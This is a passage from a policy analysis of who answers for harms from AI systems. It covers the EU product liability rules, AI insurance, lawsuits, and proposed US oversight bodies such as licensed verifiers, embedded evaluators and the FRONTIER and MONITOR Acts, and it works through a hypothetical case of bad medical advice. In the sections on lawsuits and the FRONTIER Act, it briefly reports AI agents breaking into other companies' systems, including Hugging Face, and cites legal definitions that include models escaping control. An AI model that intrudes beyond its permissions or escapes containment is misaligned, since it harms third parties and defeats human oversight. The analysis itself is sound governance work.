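The closest precedents come from copyright cases against OpenAI. In October 2025 a federal judge ordered the company to hand over internal Slack messages and emails, and rejected most of its confidentiality claims because the documents were not legal advice (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion*, 2025). In March 2026 the same judge ordered it to produce sets of 78 million and 10 million chat logs, with users' identities removed, and the journal of its president, Greg Brockman (ChatGPT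 Is Eating the World blog, 2026). If courts treated a safety team's report the same way, it would be hard to withhold unless lawyers had commissioned it to get legal advice.

Courts normally let plaintiffs use a company's own records against it, though producing a document in discovery doesn't make it public or guarantee that a jury will see it. Evidence of later repairs is a partial exception. California bars plaintiffs from proving negligence with evidence of a repair made after an accident, but its Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the bar doesn't apply to strict liability claims. Federal courts generally exclude such evidence in both kinds of claim. Whether a jury heard that OpenAI had added tests for sycophancy could therefore depend on the court and the type of claim.

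### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has settled by legislation much of what American courts are still deciding. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, requires member states to update their national laws by 9 December 2026. The directive defines software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's computer or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if supplied outside commercial activity. The new rules cover products that reach the market after the December 2026 deadline, so chatbot versions released earlier remain under the old rules, although a substantial update can count as a new product.

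A victim still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes each step easier:

1. The victim presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets.
2. If the company doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also does so if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
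3. If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court presumes the rest.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. For example, a patient might suffer internal bleeding after a chatbot overlooks a prescription for blood thinners and recommends ibuprofen. The patient could present the conversation and the medical record, then ask for the company's tests of how the chatbot handles drug interactions. If the company had run such tests, it could use them in its defence, but if it refused to disclose them, the court would start from a presumption that the chatbot was defective.

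Testing also affects a defence that most member states are likely to keep. A manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control. Because the defence depends on what anyone could have known, a developer can't rely on its own failure to look for defects. If a university had already published a way to find the defect, the defence would probably fail.

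The directive's presumption about mandatory safety rules will have less effect until the AI Act's delayed requirements for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to personal property or data. Hugging Face could not have used it after the July break-in, and neither could a job applicant who lost only an interview. The European Commission proposed a companion directive to ease negligence claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025.

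### What insurers can demand

If lawsuits become expensive, companies will want insurance, and insurers will have a financial reason to find out how risky a model is. They can charge more for a poorly tested product, refuse cover until someone has evaluated it, or exclude AI altogether. Cyber insurers already do something similar by requiring customers to use two-step logins.

Some insurers have chosen to exclude claims involving generative AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Suppose a furniture shop's chatbot gives a customer the wrong instructions for fixing a bookcase to a wall, and it falls on a child. If the shop's general liability policy contained the broadest of these exclusions, the shop would have to pay the claim itself. That risk would give the shop a good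 reason to ask for test results before choosing a chatbot, though a small shop might not read its policy.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay for certain losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the model first because it needs a baseline to measure any fall in performance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, has published a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, which ties insurance to outside audits and repeated technical tests. A deployer that wants this insurance must have its agent tested, even if no law requires it.

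An insurer will test for the harms it expects to pay claims on. It has little reason to measure harms that rarely lead to successful lawsuits, such as gradual dependence on a chatbot. It also needs data on past losses to set prices, and few lawsuits over AI have reached a final judgment.

General-purpose models create a further problem for insurers because many customers rely on the same one. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% annual chance of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay about $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, it would pay more than $20 million only about once in 600 years. If all the companies use the same model and would all have claims in the same year, it would pay nothing in most years and $1 billion in one year out of 100. The average is the same, but the insurer would need far more capital to survive. It could limit how many customers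 use any one model, but many of them may not know which model they use.

Developers face the same shortage of capacity. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, although one of its sources put the amount much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion in damage that is the threshold for a catastrophic risk under Illinois law.

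### Where lawsuits fall short

Causation is the hardest thing for many victims to prove. Suppose that heavy use of a chatbot raised the annual suicide rate in some group from 3 to 5 in 100,000. The chatbot would then have caused two of every five suicides in that group. In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff has to show that the chatbot more likely than not caused the death. These figures put the probability at only 40% for each family, so every family would lose on statistics alone. A transcript could considerably strengthen an individual case, which is one reason access to logs matters.

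Lawsuits are also slow. The *Garcia* settlement came almost two years after Sewell Setzer died, and by then developers had replaced most of the models that were in use at his death. Courts can move faster when a plaintiff asks them to prevent harm. In April 2026 a woman asked a San Francisco court to keep her alleged stalker off ChatGPT. Within days the judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, as Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports. OpenAI had suspended the account the day before she sued, so the order placed little burden on the company.

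Settlements compensate families sooner and spare them a trial, but they can keep evidence from the public. The terms of the *Garcia* settlement are secret, and no jury weighed what Character Technologies knew about its product. Hospitals choosing a chatbot and parents whose children use one learned very little from the case. Judges could approve confidential payments but refuse to seal safety records, which would protect the families' privacy without hiding known dangers.

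Victims can't sue under the frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois, because only the state can enforce them. Four non-profits are instead suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under a general California statute, citing the agents' break-ins in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They want a judge to block further frontier development, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The statute doesn't provide damages, but it lets private plaintiffs who have lost money or property ask a court to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. A judge who agreed with the non-profits would have to decide when development could safely resume, with few accepted standards to go by.

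Fischer and Presta point out that computer-crime law requires intentional access, so nobody is clearly responsible when an agent breaks in without instructions. Negligence doesn't require intent, so a hacked company could argue that the developer was careless in containing its agents. But American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, and the victim's only loss may be the cost of an investigation.

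Even a victim who wins a lawsuit may not get paid if the company goes bankrupt. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, after struggling to earn revenue and facing lawsuits over minors' deaths. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits and leaves injured people to share the company's remaining assets with other creditors.

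No developer could pay in full for the largest harms. Suppose a company worth $20 billion releases a model with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $200 billion of damage. The expected harm is $200 million, so it would be worth spending up to that amount on precautions that removed the risk. But the company can lose at most $20 billion, so its own expected loss is $20 million, and the threat of a lawsuit would give it only a tenth of the incentive it should have.

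## Which new institutions are proposed, and how do they compare?

Courts mostly act after someone has been hurt, but politicians and AI executives have proposed several new bodies that could act earlier. As of December 2026, none of the federal proposals is law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, while the White House preferred voluntary measures. A White House official told Curi that the leading companies first needed to agree on what they wanted.

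### An industry body like Wall Street's

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier models. He modelled it on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for American brokerages. FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees and overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's market regulator (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). It can fine or expel its members, and a brokerage generally can't deal with the public without joining.

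Hassabis's body would start with much less power. Developers would voluntarily share new models up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The body would look for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that it could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if it found major risks. Hassabis wanted it running before the end of the year.

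Peers reports in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that the idea quickly won support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and others. Three days after Hassabis published it, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on the same template and that the Treasury secretary had been involved in developing the proposal, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing how to set up such a body.

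FINRA works partly because the law gives brokerages little choice about joining, and because it has a detailed rulebook to enforce. A voluntary AI body would at first have neither legal pressure to join nor a detailed rulebook, so a developer that disliked its findings could leave. In July, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a stronger body. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) describes his preference as an "FAA for AI" (after the Federal Aviation Administration), a federal agency that would have the power from its first day to block a model's release.

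### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access inside the company. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match this. Elon Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay but made no similar commitment, according to Lau and colleagues.

Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Amodei wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" so they can check whether a company follows its own safety practices. An evaluator working in the company's offices could notice that a team had dropped a test to save time, which querying the model would not reveal. How much the evaluator sees would still depend on the company.

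Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, called independent monitors inside companies one of the most promising suggestions, but wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that a law would have to require them. California legislators introduced a bill in December to place auditors inside the leading developers, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026).

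US bank regulators have long used this arrangement, with examiners working inside the largest banks for years at a time. These examiners can come to see problems as the bank's staff do. In 2014 Carmen Segarra, a former examiner for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, released recordings in which her colleagues seemed reluctant to challenge Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed rejected her account. Regulators can reduce this risk by moving examiners between companies every few years, but each new examiner then has to learn how the company works.

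### Licensed private verifiers

In September, California's governor signed SB 813, which sets up a state framework for certifying independent AI evaluators, and AB 1405, which sets up one for registering AI auditors. The first version of SB 813, in 2025, offered certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. Such a defence would encourage developers to get tested, but an injured person could lose compensation because a private firm had approved the model.

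The FRONTIER Act would create a national system of licensed verifiers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors. OpenAI backs it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets duties by size. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, would have to publish a safety framework and have an outsider audit its compliance every year. A "very large" one, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed verifier, which would follow these steps:

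1. At least every six months, the verifier reports on whether the company's safeguards are adequate. It sends the report to the company and to a new official in the Commerce Department at the same moment, so the company can't edit it first.
2. The company has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done, or will do, about each recommended repair.
3. The verifier has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
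4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends its response and the verifier's opinion to the official, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

The verifier can demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, which is considerably more than outside evaluators get now. But it has to ask for these, whereas Amodei's evaluators would already be on site.

If the verifier concludes that a catastrophe may be imminent, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on new findings. A company that defied an order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day.

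The Act's test of adequate safeguards is loose. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each. A model that brings benefits worth $100 billion a year and has a 10% annual chance of causing $500 billion of damage could pass, because the expected damage is $50 billion a year. Few regulators of nuclear plants or aircraft would accept that trade-off, especially when the people who benefit are not the ones at risk.

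Verifiers would also face unusual incentives, because the July text makes a licensed verifier immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Yet Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this approach, wants verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes", according to a statement that Capitol Releases published. The immunity has a practical justification, since one claim could bankrupt any testing firm and insurers might refuse to cover it.

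The main threat to a verifier would be losing its licence. The government would have to revoke the licence if a model that the verifier approved turned out to be unsafe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the company failed to make. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report bad news, but also a reason to list every weakness they can think of, which might make the important ones harder to notice.

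The July version would also have stopped states from setting their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements for developers on catastrophic risk, which threatened the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Act began as part of a wider draft, the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance because it overrode so many state laws. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. The news site Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the revision would leave stronger state laws alone but sets no binding federal safety standards. After the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, had also asked for language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

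### Approval before release and government evaluators

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Transformer reports that the bill would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. This would reverse the present burden of proof, as critics such as Alfour want. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a different draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) says that draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care and override state AI laws.

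The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Its sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. The bill would also introduce civil penalties, create an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and let states set stricter rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

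Transformer adds that the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Hugging Face could presumably have used such a rule, since it would not have had to show that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, a long time when developers release new models every few months.

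### An accident board and testing by rivals

GovAI's call for independent investigations could be met by a permanent public board, and the usual model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents. The NTSB can compel evidence, but it can't fine anyone or order a repair. It publishes its findings and recommends changes, and the transport department has 90 days to reply to any recommendation addressed to it. Lawyers can't use the board's reports as evidence in a damages case, so companies have less reason to fight its conclusions. Manufacturers and airlines provide technical help during an investigation, but the board controls the scope, unlike METR, which had no such control at OpenAI.

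The US government set up a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to investigate major cyberattacks. The board wrote a harsh report about Microsoft in 2024, but it had no power to demand evidence, and the new administration dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating a Chinese hacking campaign. To be independent, an AI board would need its own statute and members whom the president can't easily remove.

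No current bill creates such an institution. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to report incidents and preserve forensic records, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*. These requirements would at least help future investigators.

Musk has suggested that rival companies test one another's models before release. Rubio-Licht reports that he named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies". Rivals have the experts, computers and motivation needed to find faults. They also have a reason to exaggerate the faults they find, or to go easy on each other because every tester will later be tested. Curi reports that some people think the plan is unlikely because competition is fierce. Under this plan, a developer would give its competitors an early look at its best product.

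### The proposals side by side

The table uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act. Several proposals leave details open, and for those the table gives the arrangement their design implies.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who pays | Access | After release | Who can order a fix or withdrawal | Whom the tester answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry standards body (Hassabis) | The body's experts | Developers | The model, up to 30 days before release | Little, unless its rules expand | Nobody at first; the body could coordinate a slowdown | Its board, under federal oversight |
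| Embedded evaluators (Amodei) | Outside teams | Developers or donors | Close to an employee's | Yes, while the company allows it | The developer | Their own organisation |
| Licensed verifiers (FRONTIER Act) | Private firms | The developer | Records, staff and systems on request | Yes, for catastrophic risks | Commerce secretary, if a catastrophe is imminent | The official who licenses them |
| Approval before release (MONITOR Act) | A federal regulator | Taxpayers, perhaps with fees | What the regulator needs to decide | Depends on the terms of approval | The regulator | Congress and the courts |
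| Government evaluators (SAFE AI Act draft) | Officials inside companies | Taxpayers | From inside the company | Yes | The government, in an emergency | The government |
| Investigation board | Public investigators | Taxpayers | Evidence about an incident | Only after an incident | Nobody; the board recommends | Congress and the public |
| Testing by rivals (Musk) | Competitors | Each company | What the developer allows | No | The developer | The tester's own management |

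### Six months of bad medical advice

Suppose a chatbot handles 40 million health conversations a day. One in 5,000 is with someone who takes blood thinners and wants pain relief, and in 5% of those the model recommends ibuprofen without a warning. That makes one dangerous answer in 100,000 health conversations, or 400 a day. A hospital pharmacist notices the pattern after six months, when about 73,000 conversations have contained the bad advice. If one in 1,000 of those led to serious bleeding, about 73 people have been badly hurt.

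A check before release would probably have missed the fault. A tester who asked 20,000 typical health questions would have had about an 18% chance of seeing it, but the chance would have been better than 99% if the tester had thought to ask 100 questions about pain relief for people on blood thinners. The standards body would have been looking mainly for weapons and hacking. The MONITOR Act's regulator might have approved the model, and the developer could then have mentioned the approval in court. A rival might have found the fault, but only if it had a reason to test medical advice during the few weeks it had the model.

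Embedded evaluators would have had a better chance of catching the problem because they stay after release. They could have read users' complaints and asked why nobody had followed up. This applies to both Amodei's teams and the SAFE AI Act's officials, provided that their assignment includes ordinary medical harm.

The FRONTIER Act would not have required its verifiers to look for bad advice about ibuprofen. Like the Illinois law, it counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon, committed something like a crime without human oversight, or escaped control. The 73 injuries exceed the threshold of 50, but they happened in separate conversations, and giving bad medical advice is not one of these three behaviors. The commerce secretary could not have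 issued an emergency order either. The Act does require each new model's public report to include a way to contact the developer, which the pharmacist could have used.

The developer could fix the fault voluntarily under any of the proposals once it was known. If it refused, an embedded evaluator or a rival could only complain. The standards body could publish a warning or expel the company. The MONITOR Act's regulator could act if the law let it withdraw or amend an approval. Under the SAFE AI Act draft, officials would have to argue that a fault affecting one health conversation in 100,000 was a "serious and immediate danger".

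An order to block advice about painkillers until the repair was ready would be much better than withdrawing the whole model, which would also cut off the millions of people who were getting harmless answers. The FRONTIER Act allows emergency orders this narrow, since they may restrict a model for particular uses or people. A law about ordinary harms could do the same.

An approval rule could slow the repair. If each new version needed a 30-day review, another 12,000 people would get the bad advice before the corrected model could be released. Any such law would need a fast route for urgent fixes, with the full review afterwards.

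An investigation board would be best at explaining what went wrong. It could examine whether the fault lay in the model, a software firm's instructions or a hospital's decision to remove a warning, and it would have no stake in the answer. Air accident boards usually begin with a crash, but in this case there would be only scattered injuries that doctors had treated as ordinary bleeding, so the board would need a rule that let it open a case when reports formed a pattern.

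Compensation would mostly depend on existing law. The SAFE AI Act draft's new liability covers actions against third parties, but a patient who asked the chatbot a question is a user rather than a third party. A wrong answer also might not count as an action. The patient would probably have to bring the kind of product liability claim that American courts are still working out. The July version of the FRONTIER Act preserves such claims because it leaves generally applicable laws in place.

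All of these plans respond mainly to fears of catastrophe, and most would handle this case badly. California's new Adam's Law, which Lau and colleagues also cover, requires outside child-safety audits of companion chatbots. A similar audit of health advice would suit this case better than anything in the FRONTIER Act.

### Who has to repair the fault?

Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools." She wants standards for measurement, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed safety checks, a duty to fix deficiencies, and a "clear allocation of responsibilities". Without these, she says, evaluation could become a "checkbox exercise". She cites finance and aviation as examples of the limits of third-party checks.

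The FRONTIER Act sets deadlines for a company to describe its response and for the verifier to judge it, but the section on verification does not clearly require the company to make the repair. The new Commerce official would write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Until those rules existed, a company could reply on time that it disagreed, publish a redacted report and change nothing, unless a catastrophe was imminent. The Belfer Center found no specific public response to 86% of significant findings, so it would be unwise to rely on companies' goodwill.

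A repair rule for the ibuprofen case could give the developer 14 days to correct the model or restrict the advice, and then require someone independent to repeat the 100 targeted questions. Bogen's point about allocating duties also applies here. The developer would have to tell software firms and hospitals about the fault, the firms would have to update their instructions, and the hospitals would have to contact patients who might have followed the advice. If the law assigned only the developer's duty, 73,000 people might never hear that the advice was wrong.

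### Capture and scarce experts

Critics worry most about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The danger is clearest for a standards body that developers fund and helped design. The SEC oversees FINRA and can reject its rules. An AI standards body would need a supervisor with similar power and a board on which developers were a minority.

Paying verifiers through a common fund would also help. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer hires its own verifier and can presumably replace it with a more lenient one. To limit this, the Act sets rules on conflicts of interest and requires an annual federal report on verifiers' independence. The Commerce official can also order a new assessment at any time to check a verifier's findings. These protections are useful, but none removes the verifier's incentive to please the developer that hired it.

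Government testing avoids that incentive, but an administration could pressure its evaluators to pass a favoured company or fail one it disliked. This concern is plausible because the existing federal testing centre has already stopped publishing its research. The safest arrangement would probably use both private and public testers and let each publish without its funders' permission.

Every plan also competes for the same few experts. Curi reports that a former Trump adviser suggested asking John Carmack, a celebrated video game programmer, to step in, which suggests that few candidates would be acceptable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, points out that a testing requirement is only as effective as the agency's ability to keep up with releases. It adds that with only about five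 frontier developers, a government-run system could be faster and more independent than a new private market.

A public testing team could be fairly small. If five developers each released six major versions a year, and each version took ten specialists a month to test, testing would take 300 person-months a year, or 25 full-time specialists. A government could afford to pay them well. Placing teams inside every company would require more specialists, and several competing verifiers would divide the supply further. This is one of the better arguments for starting with a single public team and licensing private firms later.

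### Antitrust

US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI broke this law by coordinating a slowdown. They can point out that Altman publicly matched Amodei's commitment within a day. But competitors may lawfully react to each other's announcements, so the plaintiffs need evidence of an actual agreement.

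Developers who agreed to delay their models because racing is dangerous might not be able to defend the agreement in an antitrust case by citing safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court said this amounted to arguing that competition itself was unreasonable, and it could reject the developers' defence for the same reason.

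The risk varies a lot between the proposals. It is fairly low for companies that share test methods or report faults to each other. Joint decisions about when to release a model are much riskier, and so is Musk's plan if the testers learn about their rivals' prices or launch dates. A standards body that could "coordinate" a slowdown would be at risk unless the government made the decision. Under the MONITOR Act or the FRONTIER Act, a regulator would issue the order, so a company that obeyed it would not be conspiring with anyone.

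The Associated Press reported that Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems the better first step because an exemption written for safety could also protect companies that wanted to keep prices high or block new competitors.

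### Delay, large firms and foreign models

Delaying each model by a month makes people wait longer for better medical advice or repairs to software flaws, and a developer that loses its lead loses money. The delay is easiest to justify when a failure would be severe and hard to reverse, as with biological weapons or the release of a model's weights. For faults like the ibuprofen error, which testers are likely to miss anyway, a short, closely monitored trial on a small share of users would find more of them with less delay.

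New rules can also protect big companies from newcomers that can't afford to comply. The FRONTIER Act reserves its most expensive duty, paying for a verifier, for the largest developers. If a verifier cost $20 million a year, a company in the top tier would spend at most 1.2% of its revenue on it. That cost would exceed the entire revenue of the smallest "large" developer, which doesn't have to pay it. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin's argument that Congress shouldn't regulate every developer the same way.

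Like the state laws, however, the tiers could miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. The July text lets officials raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them, so as training becomes more efficient, the Act would cover fewer of the dangerous models unless Congress amended it.

American rules also have limited force over models from abroad. A foreign company that sells access to a frontier model in the United States would come under the FRONTIER Act, but an order to stop would not delete copies of an open-weight model that Americans had already downloaded. Kahn (2026) notes in *A FINRA for AI?* that China's Moonshot surprised the industry with its Kimi K3 model in July, so this is a practical concern. Opponents of regulation also argue that slowing American developers would let Chinese ones take the lead.

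Regulating hosted services may be a partial answer. In the ibuprofen case, most of the 40 million daily conversations would be on a hosted service, which a government can regulate wherever the developer is based. Biological weapons are harder, because one person with a downloaded model might be enough. Countries would need to agree on when not to publish weights that pose this risk. This is why the inclusion of Chinese companies is the most interesting part of Musk's plan. The US Treasury secretary said in September that there was an opening for safety talks with Beijing.

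### Preparing everyone else

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan propose a different emphasis, calling for institutional reform and describing society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think that how fast people and organisations change will determine the pace of its effects.

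None of the seven institutions in the table offers resilience, which means limiting the damage a failure does. In the ibuprofen case, pharmacists could ask everyone who buys the drug whether they take blood thinners, and hospitals could ask patients with unexplained bleeding whether they had followed a chatbot's advice. These checks would work whichever company made the model, including a foreign one, and even if every evaluator had missed the fault. They would also protect people from bad advice from a website or a neighbour.

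This approach has two weaknesses as an answer to who should be accountable. It moves much of the work and cost to people who didn't build the model, such as busy pharmacists, and it needs information that only developers hold. A pharmacist can ask about blood thinners because doctors have known about that danger for decades, but can't watch for a new kind of error that the developer has noticed and not disclosed. Kapoor and colleagues pair resilience with institutional reform. A sensible first reform would be to require developers to warn pharmacists, hospitals and other services about known faults.
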